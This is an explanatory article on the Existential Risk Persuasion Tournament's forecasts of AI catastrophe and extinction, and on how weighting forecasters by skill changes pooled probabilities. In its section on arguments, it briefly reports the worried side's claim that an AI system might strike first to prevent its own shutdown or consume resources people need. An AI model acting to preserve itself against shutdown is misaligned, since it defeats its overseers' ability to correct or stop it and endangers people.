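# Weighting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecasts of AI extinction by forecasting skill

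## What did the tournament ask, and what did participants say about AI extinction?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated how likely humanity is to suffer a global catastrophe, or to die out, before the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Participants gave probabilities for disasters from nuclear weapons, pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and other sources, argued about them in teams, and revised them. Their final answers to the same question about AI differed by several orders of magnitude.

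The organisers summarised those answers as single numbers, weighting everyone within a group equally. An alternative is to give more weight to people who have shown more skill at forecasting. Whether that would change the numbers depends first on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

### Participants and stages

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its origins and design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, shortly after the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his own risk estimates in *The Precipice*. Many people cited Ord's estimates, but they came from one person, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with.

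The organisers recruited two main groups. One was superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The label goes back to the Good Judgment Project, which won a contest organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes success in that contest as moving probabilities as quickly as possible toward 0 for things that did not happen and toward 1 for things that did, while avoiding the steep penalties for confident mistakes. The contest's questions looked ahead a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

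The second group consisted of experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological risk, and some people who study existential risk in general. About 500 people applied, and research assistants sorted through the applications. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have worked the other way, since Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they would stay out because they thought the experts were wrong.

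The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's summary of the biological questions. Hadshar's companion summary of the AI results reverses the two totals. That cannot be right, because it would mean there were only 80 superforecasters, and the same summary lists 88 who answered the AI questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other directly. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' conclusions and updated again. Participants also wrote out their reasons at every stage, which came to more than five million words.

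### The questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the XPT had 172 questions with short, medium and long horizons. One participant mentions 59, presumably because the larger figure counts each date as a separate question. Everyone had to answer the core questions about existential risk, most of which asked for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024, and could choose to answer more.

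Karger says the team spent perhaps six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined an AI *catastrophe* as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI *extinction* as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the world population below 5,000. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades, so neither would clearly count even as a catastrophe. A disaster that left a few island populations alive would not count as extinction.

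These are the median answers at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them:

| Question | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

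The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, though both medians are tiny. For catastrophe by 2100 the ratio is between five and six, so the two groups disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and less about whether that catastrophe would lead to extinction.

Both groups put the probability of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. There is a usable historical record for these causes, and Karger treats the agreement as evidence that experts do not simply give higher numbers to every kind of catastrophe. The superforecasters also expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for advanced AI, defined by a demanding list of capabilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked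 participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. The starting figures differ from the table because fewer people answered the survey.

Participants still disagreed about whether such systems would, or could, kill nearly everyone. The sceptical arguments that Hadshar collected from the teams' write-ups emphasise practical obstacles: millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down, and humans would fight back. Sceptics also expected regulators to act, and people to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried side answered that a system might attack first to prevent its own shutdown,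 or might use up resources that people need to live. They argued that it would have many possible means of killing people, including engineered pathogens, and might need to succeed only once. They also thought people would be tempted to hand over control for the sake of efficiency, whatever the danger.

It is unclear how literally to take the small percentages. The organisers put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. They then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. A follow-up suggested that some respondents were just picking the lowest number on the list, so the second answer is not obviously better than the first. When Karger described the exercise in 2024, nobody had tried it on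 the superforecasters or experts.

### Medians, means and log-odds

When answers vary this much, the overall estimate depends heavily on how they are combined. Suppose five people put the probability of some disaster at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The mean is 6.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the last person. The median, the middle answer, is 0.4%.

A third method converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), averages the results, and converts the average back to a probability. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%, so small probabilities stay well separated instead of bunching near zero. The five answers become −11.51, −6.91, −5.52, −3.48 and −0.85. Their average is −5.65, or a probability of 0.35%.

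One person's change of mind also affects the three methods differently. If the most worried of the five moves from 30% to 60%, the mean rises to 12.7%, while the log-odds pool rises only to 0.45%. If instead the least worried moves from 0.001% to one in a billion, the mean barely changes, but the log-odds pool falls to 0.06%. The median stays at 0.4% in both cases. This stability makes the median attractive for a tournament in which a few people gave extreme answers at either end, and nobody can say how seriously to take the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. But the median is unaffected by how extreme those answers are, even if one of the people who gave them turns out to have good reasons.

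The real data behave much like the example. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and experts, converting each to a constant annual risk. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, had answered exactly zero. Grilo left these answers out because a single zero makes the average log-odds minus infinity and the pooled probability zero. Among the rest, the annual risk at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times that at the 5th. Over the whole period, these risks amount to roughly 37% and one in a million. The mean annual risk was 0.120%, the median was 0.0129%, and averaging the log-odds gave 0.0055%.

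The highest of these is about 22 times the lowest, a larger ratio than that between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' medians for 2100. Anyone who says that weighting has moved the XPT estimate therefore needs to specify which pool's estimate they started with.

### Scores and prizes

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy through a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The best-known is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If someone believes an event has a 20% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 5% instead, it is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825, which is worse. In general, a person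 who believes q and says p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

The rule is still proper for extinction questions, but it gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecast of 3% will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% a score of about 0.00001, a difference too small to motivate anybody. If AI has caused extinction, no one will be alive to receive a prize. The year 2100 is also too far off for a prize to matter to people forecasting in 2022. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described ordinary tournaments as a poor fit for a subject with such slow feedback on accuracy.

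For questions up to 2030, the organisers held prize money in escrow, to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For later dates, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what superforecasters and experts will forecast. They gave separate prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

On the long-run questions, participants gave their own beliefs and also predicted the two groups' answers. Hadshar describes these forecasts as incentivised, but according to Karger, money depended only on the predictions, and the published results rest mainly on the unpaid beliefs. The headline figures of 0.38% and 3% therefore come from people who had no financial stake in them, though as far as anyone can tell they answered sincerely.

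### Four months of argument

The tournament's designers hoped that participants with different kinds of knowledge would learn from each other and move closer to agreement. Between the first and last stages, the superforecasters' median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the two medians narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from 12 to about 8.

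Even this may overstate the effect of the debate. According to figures in the discussion under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the first and final expert medians came from somewhat different groups. Karger doubts that the dropouts would have changed their minds much, but he also does not rely on the statistical significance of the shift. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

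The format may be partly to blame. Participants complained of week-long waits for replies and of hastily written notes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the attempts at persuasion covered too many questions to reach the real points of dispute. He also wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small share of the participants. Karger, who read the arguments as they unfolded, found some of the exchanges excellent and others childish. In one pattern, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would dismiss it as one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would end there.

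The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a better format, bringing together 22 people from the two ends of the debate to work on AI alone. By Karger's account, the two groups started at about 25% and 0.1%, spent about 50 to 100 hours on the question, and came to understand each other's arguments well, but still barely converged.

The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts is a practical problem for anyone who needs a single number. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks, his results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. Averaging the two isn't safe because, as Karger warns, the truth need not lie between them. Choosing the group with better credentials isn't enough either, because the superforecasters have the track record and the experts have the subject knowledge. A finer approach is to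 assess which individuals have earned more trust. Two records from the XPT might help with this. They show how accurate each participant was on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and how well each predicted the other participants' answers.

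## When does weighting people by skill change a pooled probability?

Either record gives each participant a score, and the several ways of turning those scores into a pooled probability can produce noticeably different probabilities from the same data.

### Three ways to use a score

One option is a weighted mean of the log-odds. If person i has log-odds b_i and weight w_i, the pool is

B = Σ w_i b_i / Σ w_i

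and the pooled probability is 1/(1 + e^(−B)). Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight changes nothing.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work on pooling, lists many rules for turning scores into weights. In 1969, Bates and Granger suggested weighting each forecaster in inverse proportion to her past squared error. Stock and Watson later raised the error to a power k. Everyone counts equally when k = 0, and a higher k gives the best forecasters a larger share of the weight. If two people have Brier scores of 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 when k = 1 and 4 to 1 when k = 2. Other rules use only people's ranks, which limits the influence of an extreme score.

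To compute a weighted median with the same weights, we sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up their weights in that order. The pooled probability is the first forecast at which the running total reaches at least half of Σ w_i.

The bluntest method pools only the forecasts of the top fraction of scorers, giving each of them a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.

Here is an invented panel of nine people. A higher score is better, and the score also serves as the weight.

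| Person | Forecast | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | −9.21 | 3 |
| B | 0.03% | −8.11 | 5 |
| C | 0.1% | −6.91 | 1 |
| D | 0.2% | −6.21 | 8 |
| E | 0.5% | −5.29 | 2 |
| F | 1% | −4.60 | 9 |
| G | 3% | −3.48 | 4 |
| H | 10% | −2.20 | 7 |
| I | 30% | −0.85 | 6 |

With equal weights, the mean log-odds is −5.21, or a probability of 0.55%. Weighting by score raises it to −4.69, or 0.91%. The median rises from 0.5% to 1%, because the running total of weights is 19 at E and 28 at F, so it passes half the total (22.5) at F. Keeping only the top-scoring third leaves D, F and H, whose mean log-odds gives 1.3%.

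### Why skill alone does not move the pool

A short derivation shows what drives the weighted mean. For any two lists of numbers, the mean of the products w_i b_i equals the product of the two means plus the covariance. Dividing by the mean weight gives

weighted mean = unweighted mean + covariance of w and b / mean weight

The covariance is the correlation r between weight and belief, times the two standard deviations (SDs). So

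weighted mean = unweighted mean + r × (SD of weights / mean weight) × SD of beliefs

In the panel, the correlation r between weights and beliefs is 0.39, the SD of the weights is 0.52 times their mean, and the SD of the beliefs is 2.58 log-odds units. The product of these three numbers is 0.51, so weighting multiplies the pooled odds by e^0.51, or about 1.67, which raises the pooled probability from 0.55% to 0.91%.

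Skill enters this formula only through r. Even if the people with the highest weights are the best forecasters in the world, r is zero in expectation when their views about AI are spread out like everyone else's, and so is the shift. Steeper weights don't change this, because they only multiply r by a larger number. The pooled probability may deserve more trust if good forecasters endorse it, but their endorsement doesn't change it.

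For example, if A and I swap scores, the scores are just as unequal as before, but r drops to −0.03 and the weighted log-odds mean falls back to 0.52%. The weighted median is still 1%, and the top third is still D, F and H. The identity applies only to means, and in a panel this small the other two methods depend heavily on which forecasters are near the middle or the cutoff.

The identity also holds for a plain mean of probabilities, but r then depends mostly on the scores of the few people with high forecasts. With the original scores, weighting raises the panel's mean probability from 5.0% to 6.1%, a much smaller proportional change than on the log-odds scale.

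For selecting a top fraction, it's easier to work with the correlation ρ between score and belief. Assume that the two follow a bivariate normal distribution. Someone whose score is k SDs above average then has an expected belief ρ × k SDs above average. So the shift from keeping the top fraction f is

shift = ρ × (φ(z) / f) × SD of beliefs

where z is the cutoff in SDs and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The ratio φ(z)/f is the average standardised score of the people kept. It is 1.27 for the top quarter and 1.40 for the top fifth.

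If the SD is 2.5 log-odds units, which is an assumption, and the correlation is 0.15, keeping the top quarter shifts the pool by 0.15 × 1.27 × 2.5 = 0.48. This multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which would raise a pool at 0.38% to 0.61%. Keeping the top fifth would multiply the odds by 1.7. With a correlation this weak, the median moves by nearly the same amount as the mean. For the top quarter, a shift as large as the eightfold gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians would need a correlation of about 0.66.

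The assumed SD may well be too low. Grilo's 5th and 95th percentiles for the XPT, about one in a million and 37%, would imply an SD of about 4 if the log-odds were normally distributed. The same correlation of 0.15 would then multiply the top quarter's odds by 2.1. But the very low answers increase the estimated SD, and forecasters may not have meant them literally.

Chance alone can also produce shifts of this size. If the log-odds of 160 participants have an SD of 2.5, picking a quarter of them at random would typically move the mean log-odds up or down by about 0.34. That changes the odds by a factor of 1.4, not much less than the 1.6 produced by a real correlation of 0.15. A modest difference between the top quarter and everyone else is therefore weak evidence that skill is correlated with belief. The correlation across all participants is a better guide because it uses everyone's score,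 not just whether they made the cutoff.

### Weighting on questions with known answers

The case for weighting rests on its record where outcomes are available. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used data from a website where volunteers gave probabilities for current events, with deadlines from three days to six months away. The crowd got a quadratic score for each event, from 0 to 100, with 75 for an uninformative forecast of 50%. They then measured how much each person added to the crowd:

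C_j = average over events of (crowd's score with person j − crowd's score without person j)

Their *contribution-weighted model* drops everyone whose C_j is negative and weights the rest in proportion to C_j. The pool is a weighted mean of probabilities, not log-odds. Of the 1,233 volunteers, 420 had forecast at least ten of the 104 events, and 220 of those made positive contributions. To predict each event, the researchers computed the weights from the other events.

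| Pool | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights, 220 positive contributors | 88.26 |
| Equal weights, same 220 people | 86.46 |
| Equal weights, all 420 | 83.73 |
| Weights from own past scores, top 220 | 80.07 |
| Weights from own past scores, all 420 | 77.35 |

Contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the equal-weight score and a perfect 100, and more than half of that gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting people by their own past accuracy did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen attribute this to the high correlation between people's forecasts. Almost everyone does well on some events and badly on others, so raw scores do little to separate people. People earn a higher contribution score by being right when the crowd is wrong. Someone who always agrees with the crowd gets a contribution score of about zero, however accurate she is.

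The model also outperformed equal weights on 90 later events, scoring 87.90 against 83.56 overall and doing better on 71 of them. On the economic events, it scored lower than equal weights, 78.59 against 83.73. In a second study, of professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank, it raised the score for inflation forecasts from 57.86 to 60.97. For GDP growth, both pools scored below a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability, so there was little expertise to find. Skill also didn't transfer well between the two subjects, as 41% of the forecasters made positive contributions on one and negative contributions on the other.

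Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later tested the model in a multiyear geopolitical tournament. According to Good Judgment Project slides, the model works best when the crowd contains real expertise, for example after training or teamwork.

Risk analysts have a longer record with a different method, Roger Cooke's *classical model*. As Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe it, experts answer calibration questions from their own field along with the questions of real interest. The experts don't know the calibration answers, but the analysts know them or will learn them later. For each quantity an expert gives percentiles, typically the 5th, 50th and 95th. The model computes two scores from these:

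- Statistical accuracy is a p-value. It measures how probable a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would be if the expert's stated percentiles were right.
- Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if her statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analysts choose the cutoff that makes the pooled forecast perform best. The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions.

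Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 when the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Reusing the questions favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage on the combined score was 3.4 to 1 on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 to 1 on the held-out ones.

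Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts. On held-out questions, the weighted pools had somewhat lower statistical accuracy than the equal-weight pools (0.43 against 0.54) but compensated by being more informative. This gain in informativeness has no clear counterpart in the XPT's extinction question, where each person gives a single probability, with no interval to narrow.

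Other researchers have found less advantage from performance weights. In a preliminary check, Clemen found that they outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 earlier studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none in a larger set of 40. These tests left out one question at a time, which Cooke objects is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. If weights depend on how well each expert fits the data, the two get equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives that tail a probability of only 32%. The objection is sound within limits, though Cooke is defending his own method.

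### Noisy scores and equal weights

Economists have pooled forecasts for decades, and they often find that sophisticated weights fail to beat a simple average. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle". *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights from limited data.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* how estimating the weights affects a pooled forecast. Take two unbiased forecasts y1 and y2 with independent errors, and pool them as w × y1 + (1 − w) × y2. If w is fixed, the variance of the pool's error is w² × var(y1) + (1 − w)² × var(y2). If w is an estimate that is independent of the forecasts, the variance has an extra term, var(w) × var(y1 − y2). If the estimate is correlated with the forecasts, the pool can also be biased, even though neither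 forecast is.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first is 0.6, which gives a pooled variance of 0.600, only slightly below the 0.625 from equal weights. If the estimated weight is centred on 0.6 but has an SD of 0.2, estimation error adds 0.2² × 2.5 = 0.1, raising the variance to 0.700. The estimated weight beats equal weights only if its SD is below 0.1. Breaking even takes roughly two dozen resolved questions if the forecast errors are normally distributed and independent across questions.

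The theoretically best weights depend on how each person's errors covary with everyone else's, so larger panels require more estimates. With 160 participants, there are 12,720 pairs. Smith and Wallis's results support the common advice to ignore these covariances and use only each person's own accuracy. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that an estimate of the best weight is often further from the true best weight than an equal weight is.

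It is also hard to tell from data whether the weights have helped. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests generally can't distinguish a pool with estimated weights from an equally weighted pool of the same forecasts. A non-significant difference is therefore poor evidence that weighting is useless. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), even when everyone performs equally well in expectation, equal weights are best only under a further condition. The best fixed weights in that case are the ones that maximise expected disagreement within the pool.

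The effect of weighting by skill depends heavily on the amount of data. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by starting with thousands of people, asking more than 100 questions over about nine months, and keeping the top 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute has 38 resolved XPT questions and far fewer people.

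A common remedy is to shrink the weights towards equality:

new weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × mean weight

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and should be lower when the scores are noisier. Clemen and Winkler gave a Bayesian version in 1986. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) explains that this version moves the weights towards a simple average but still lets the data shift them away from it. In the two-forecast example, the best choice is λ = 0.2, which reduces the variance to 0.620. This is lower than the variance with the raw estimated weight, and slightly lower than with equal weights.

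In the identity, shrinking multiplies the SD of the weights by λ and leaves r and the mean weight unchanged, so it also multiplies the shift in the pool by λ. With λ = 0.5, the invented panel's log-odds pool moves from 0.55% to 0.70%, compared with 0.91% without shrinking. Diebold and Shin's method, which *Forecast combinations* also covers, first sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality. This resembles taking an equal average of a top group, which worked well for Budescu and Chen's inflation forecasters. Averaging the top six contributors equally gave the best results there, although groups of one or two did worse than the whole crowd.

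Shrinkage can't recover a correlation that noise has weakened. If the noise in people's scores is unrelated to their views on AI, it pulls the correlation between score and belief towards zero. For example, if the true correlation between skill and belief is 0.3 but only a quarter of the variance in scores reflects skill, the observed correlation will be about 0.15, because noise multiplies it by the square root of that share. With an SD of 2.5 in log-odds, keeping the top quarter by score would then multiply the odds by 1.6, compared with 2.6 for the top quarter by actual skill.

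## How was short-run accuracy measured, and who did well?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed them that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI questions.

### From forecasts to scores

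The 38 questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of questions on each subject, so it is unclear how much AI counts towards anyone's overall score. Some of the questions may also overlap. If the institute counted each date separately, as it seems to have done for the 172, some of the 38 are the same question with different deadlines, and anyone who was right about one deadline was probably right about the next.

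An overall score has to combine two kinds of forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a probability, and the Brier score applies. For a quantity, such as the cost of hydrogen, forecasters usually give percentiles. The standard penalty for a percentile is the *pinball loss*. If q is the forecast for the percentile τ and y is the outcome, then

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

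If hydrogen ends up costing $7.50 per kilogram, a forecaster whose 95th percentile was $6 has a loss of 0.95 × 1.50 = 1.43, while one whose 95th percentile was $9 has a loss of 0.05 × 1.50 = 0.08. Both were off by $1.50, but the first has a larger loss because she gave a cost above $6 only a 5% chance.

Pinball losses for hydrogen are in dollars, while Brier scores run from 0 to 1. To put them on one scale, analysts commonly standardise each question:

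z = (average loss of everyone who answered − this person's loss) / SD of those losses

They then average each person's z over the questions she answered. The institute gives its results in SDs, so it must have standardised at some point, but its summary doesn't include the scoring formulas or the details of this step. Those details can change who ranks highest. For example, standardising question by question gives every question the same influence, even one where all the forecasts were between 0% and 2% and the event didn't happen.

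Missing answers also complicate the scoring, because nobody had to answer every shorter-run question and most people probably answered only some of the 38. Someone whose average z is 0.5 on the ten questions she answered scores 0.5 if the analysts ignore the other 28, but 0.13 if they fill in the average score of zero for each of those. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts, describes filling in the average as the least severe penalty. It helps weak forecasters, since an average of −0.5 on ten questions would rise to −0.13. The effect is much like shrinking the weights of people who answered few questions.

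The institute's summary doesn't specify how it treated missing answers or whether it scored people's first or last forecasts. About half the experts dropped out before the end, so scores based on final forecasts would describe only those who stayed.

### Groups, crowds and simple rules

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores are normally distributed, that is the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and a random member of the more accurate group would beat a random member of the less accurate one about 55% of the time.

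This rules out either superforecasters or experts being far better overall, but the groups may still have differed in skill. Two groups of 80 people would need to differ by about 0.3 SDs for the difference to be significant, and smaller groups, such as the AI experts alone, would need a larger gap. The comparison was also fair to the experts, because the institute scored them on questions from their own fields.

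A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 SDs below the median XPT participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. So the questions weren't so easy that anyone could do well on them. Some of the gap may come from effort, since XPT participants had teammates to argue with and up to four months to revise their answers.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one SD more accurate than individual forecasters, which would put it near the 84th percentile. Some people guess too high and others too low, so the median is often closer to the truth than most of them. Pooling helps less when everybody errs in the same direction, because the median forecast's error is then the median person's error.

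The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. If a cost was $10 in 2020, $9 in 2021 and $8 in 2022, the no-change rule gives $8 for 2024 and the trend rule gives $6. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but the institute calls the evidence for this weak.

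### Rare events and slow trends

According to the institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept moving slowly along their existing trends. On such questions, it is hard to distinguish a good forecaster from one who habitually expects little to change.

Suppose each of several events has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% for each while another says 0%. The first has the better expected Brier score, but only by 0.0001 per question, and the second scores better on the 99% of questions where the event doesn't happen. Over 20 independent questions like this, there is an 82% chance that none of the events happens and the second forecaster finishes ahead. The first forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 such questions.

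Slow trends have a similar effect. If a cost falls by 2% a year, a narrow range around the trend will score well every year. A forecaster who widens her range to allow for a breakthrough will score slightly worse in each year without one. Even if she is right that a breakthrough had a 5% chance, three years of data will usually not show it.

A forecaster can therefore score well through good judgement or through a general reluctance to predict change. That reluctance would probably also lower their forecast of AI extinction, whatever they knew about AI. Weighting by accuracy could then lower the pooled estimate even if the high scorers had no better judgement than the rest. However, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk.

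The scores probably reflect some real skill. In geopolitical tournaments, people with a record of high accuracy tend to stay accurate, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. One could test for the same stability in the XPT by splitting the 38 questions in half and checking whether the same people did well on both halves. The institute reports no such test in its summary.

### AI progress

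Forecasters who expected little change did badly on four questions about AI. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

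The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for the outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they gave each outcome less than an even chance. Their probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The four outcomes are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If we treat them as a single event and take the geometric mean of the ratios, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, as we could if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably closer to 3 to 1.

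The direction of the difference was foreseeable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, written before these outcomes were known, notes that the AI experts generally expected AI to reach certain capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. It also notes that participants agreed much more about near-term progress than about the risks.

An overall score can hide a lead like the one on the Olympiad question. Suppose one superforecaster and one expert gave their groups' probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, to that event, which happened. Their Brier scores are 0.977² = 0.955 and 0.914² = 0.835, and lower is better, so the expert is ahead by 0.119. If they give the same probabilities to other events that don't happen, the superforecaster gains 0.0069 on the expert each time and makes up the loss after 18 events.

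If the institute standardised each question separately, she could catch up much faster. If half the participants say 2.3% and half say 8.6%, everyone's score is exactly one SD from the average on every question, whatever happens, so a single non-event cancels the Olympiad miss. The lower forecast then has the better expected score whenever an event has less than a 50% chance, so the scoring is no longer proper. Real forecasts are more spread out, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

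### Climate technology

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

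On all six of these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. One explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Another is that the AI experts understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed. Both explanations may be partly true, and six questions are too few to decide between them.

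The Forecasting Research Institute reported "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts, but the experts' score combines people from several fields, so there could still be a real difference on AI. The institute's summary gives no separate accuracy score for AI experts on all the AI questions. That score would be more useful than the overall one for deciding whose views on AI to trust, although it would rest on even fewer outcomes.

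### Newer AI forecasts

Later forecasts of AI progress show a similar ordering. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

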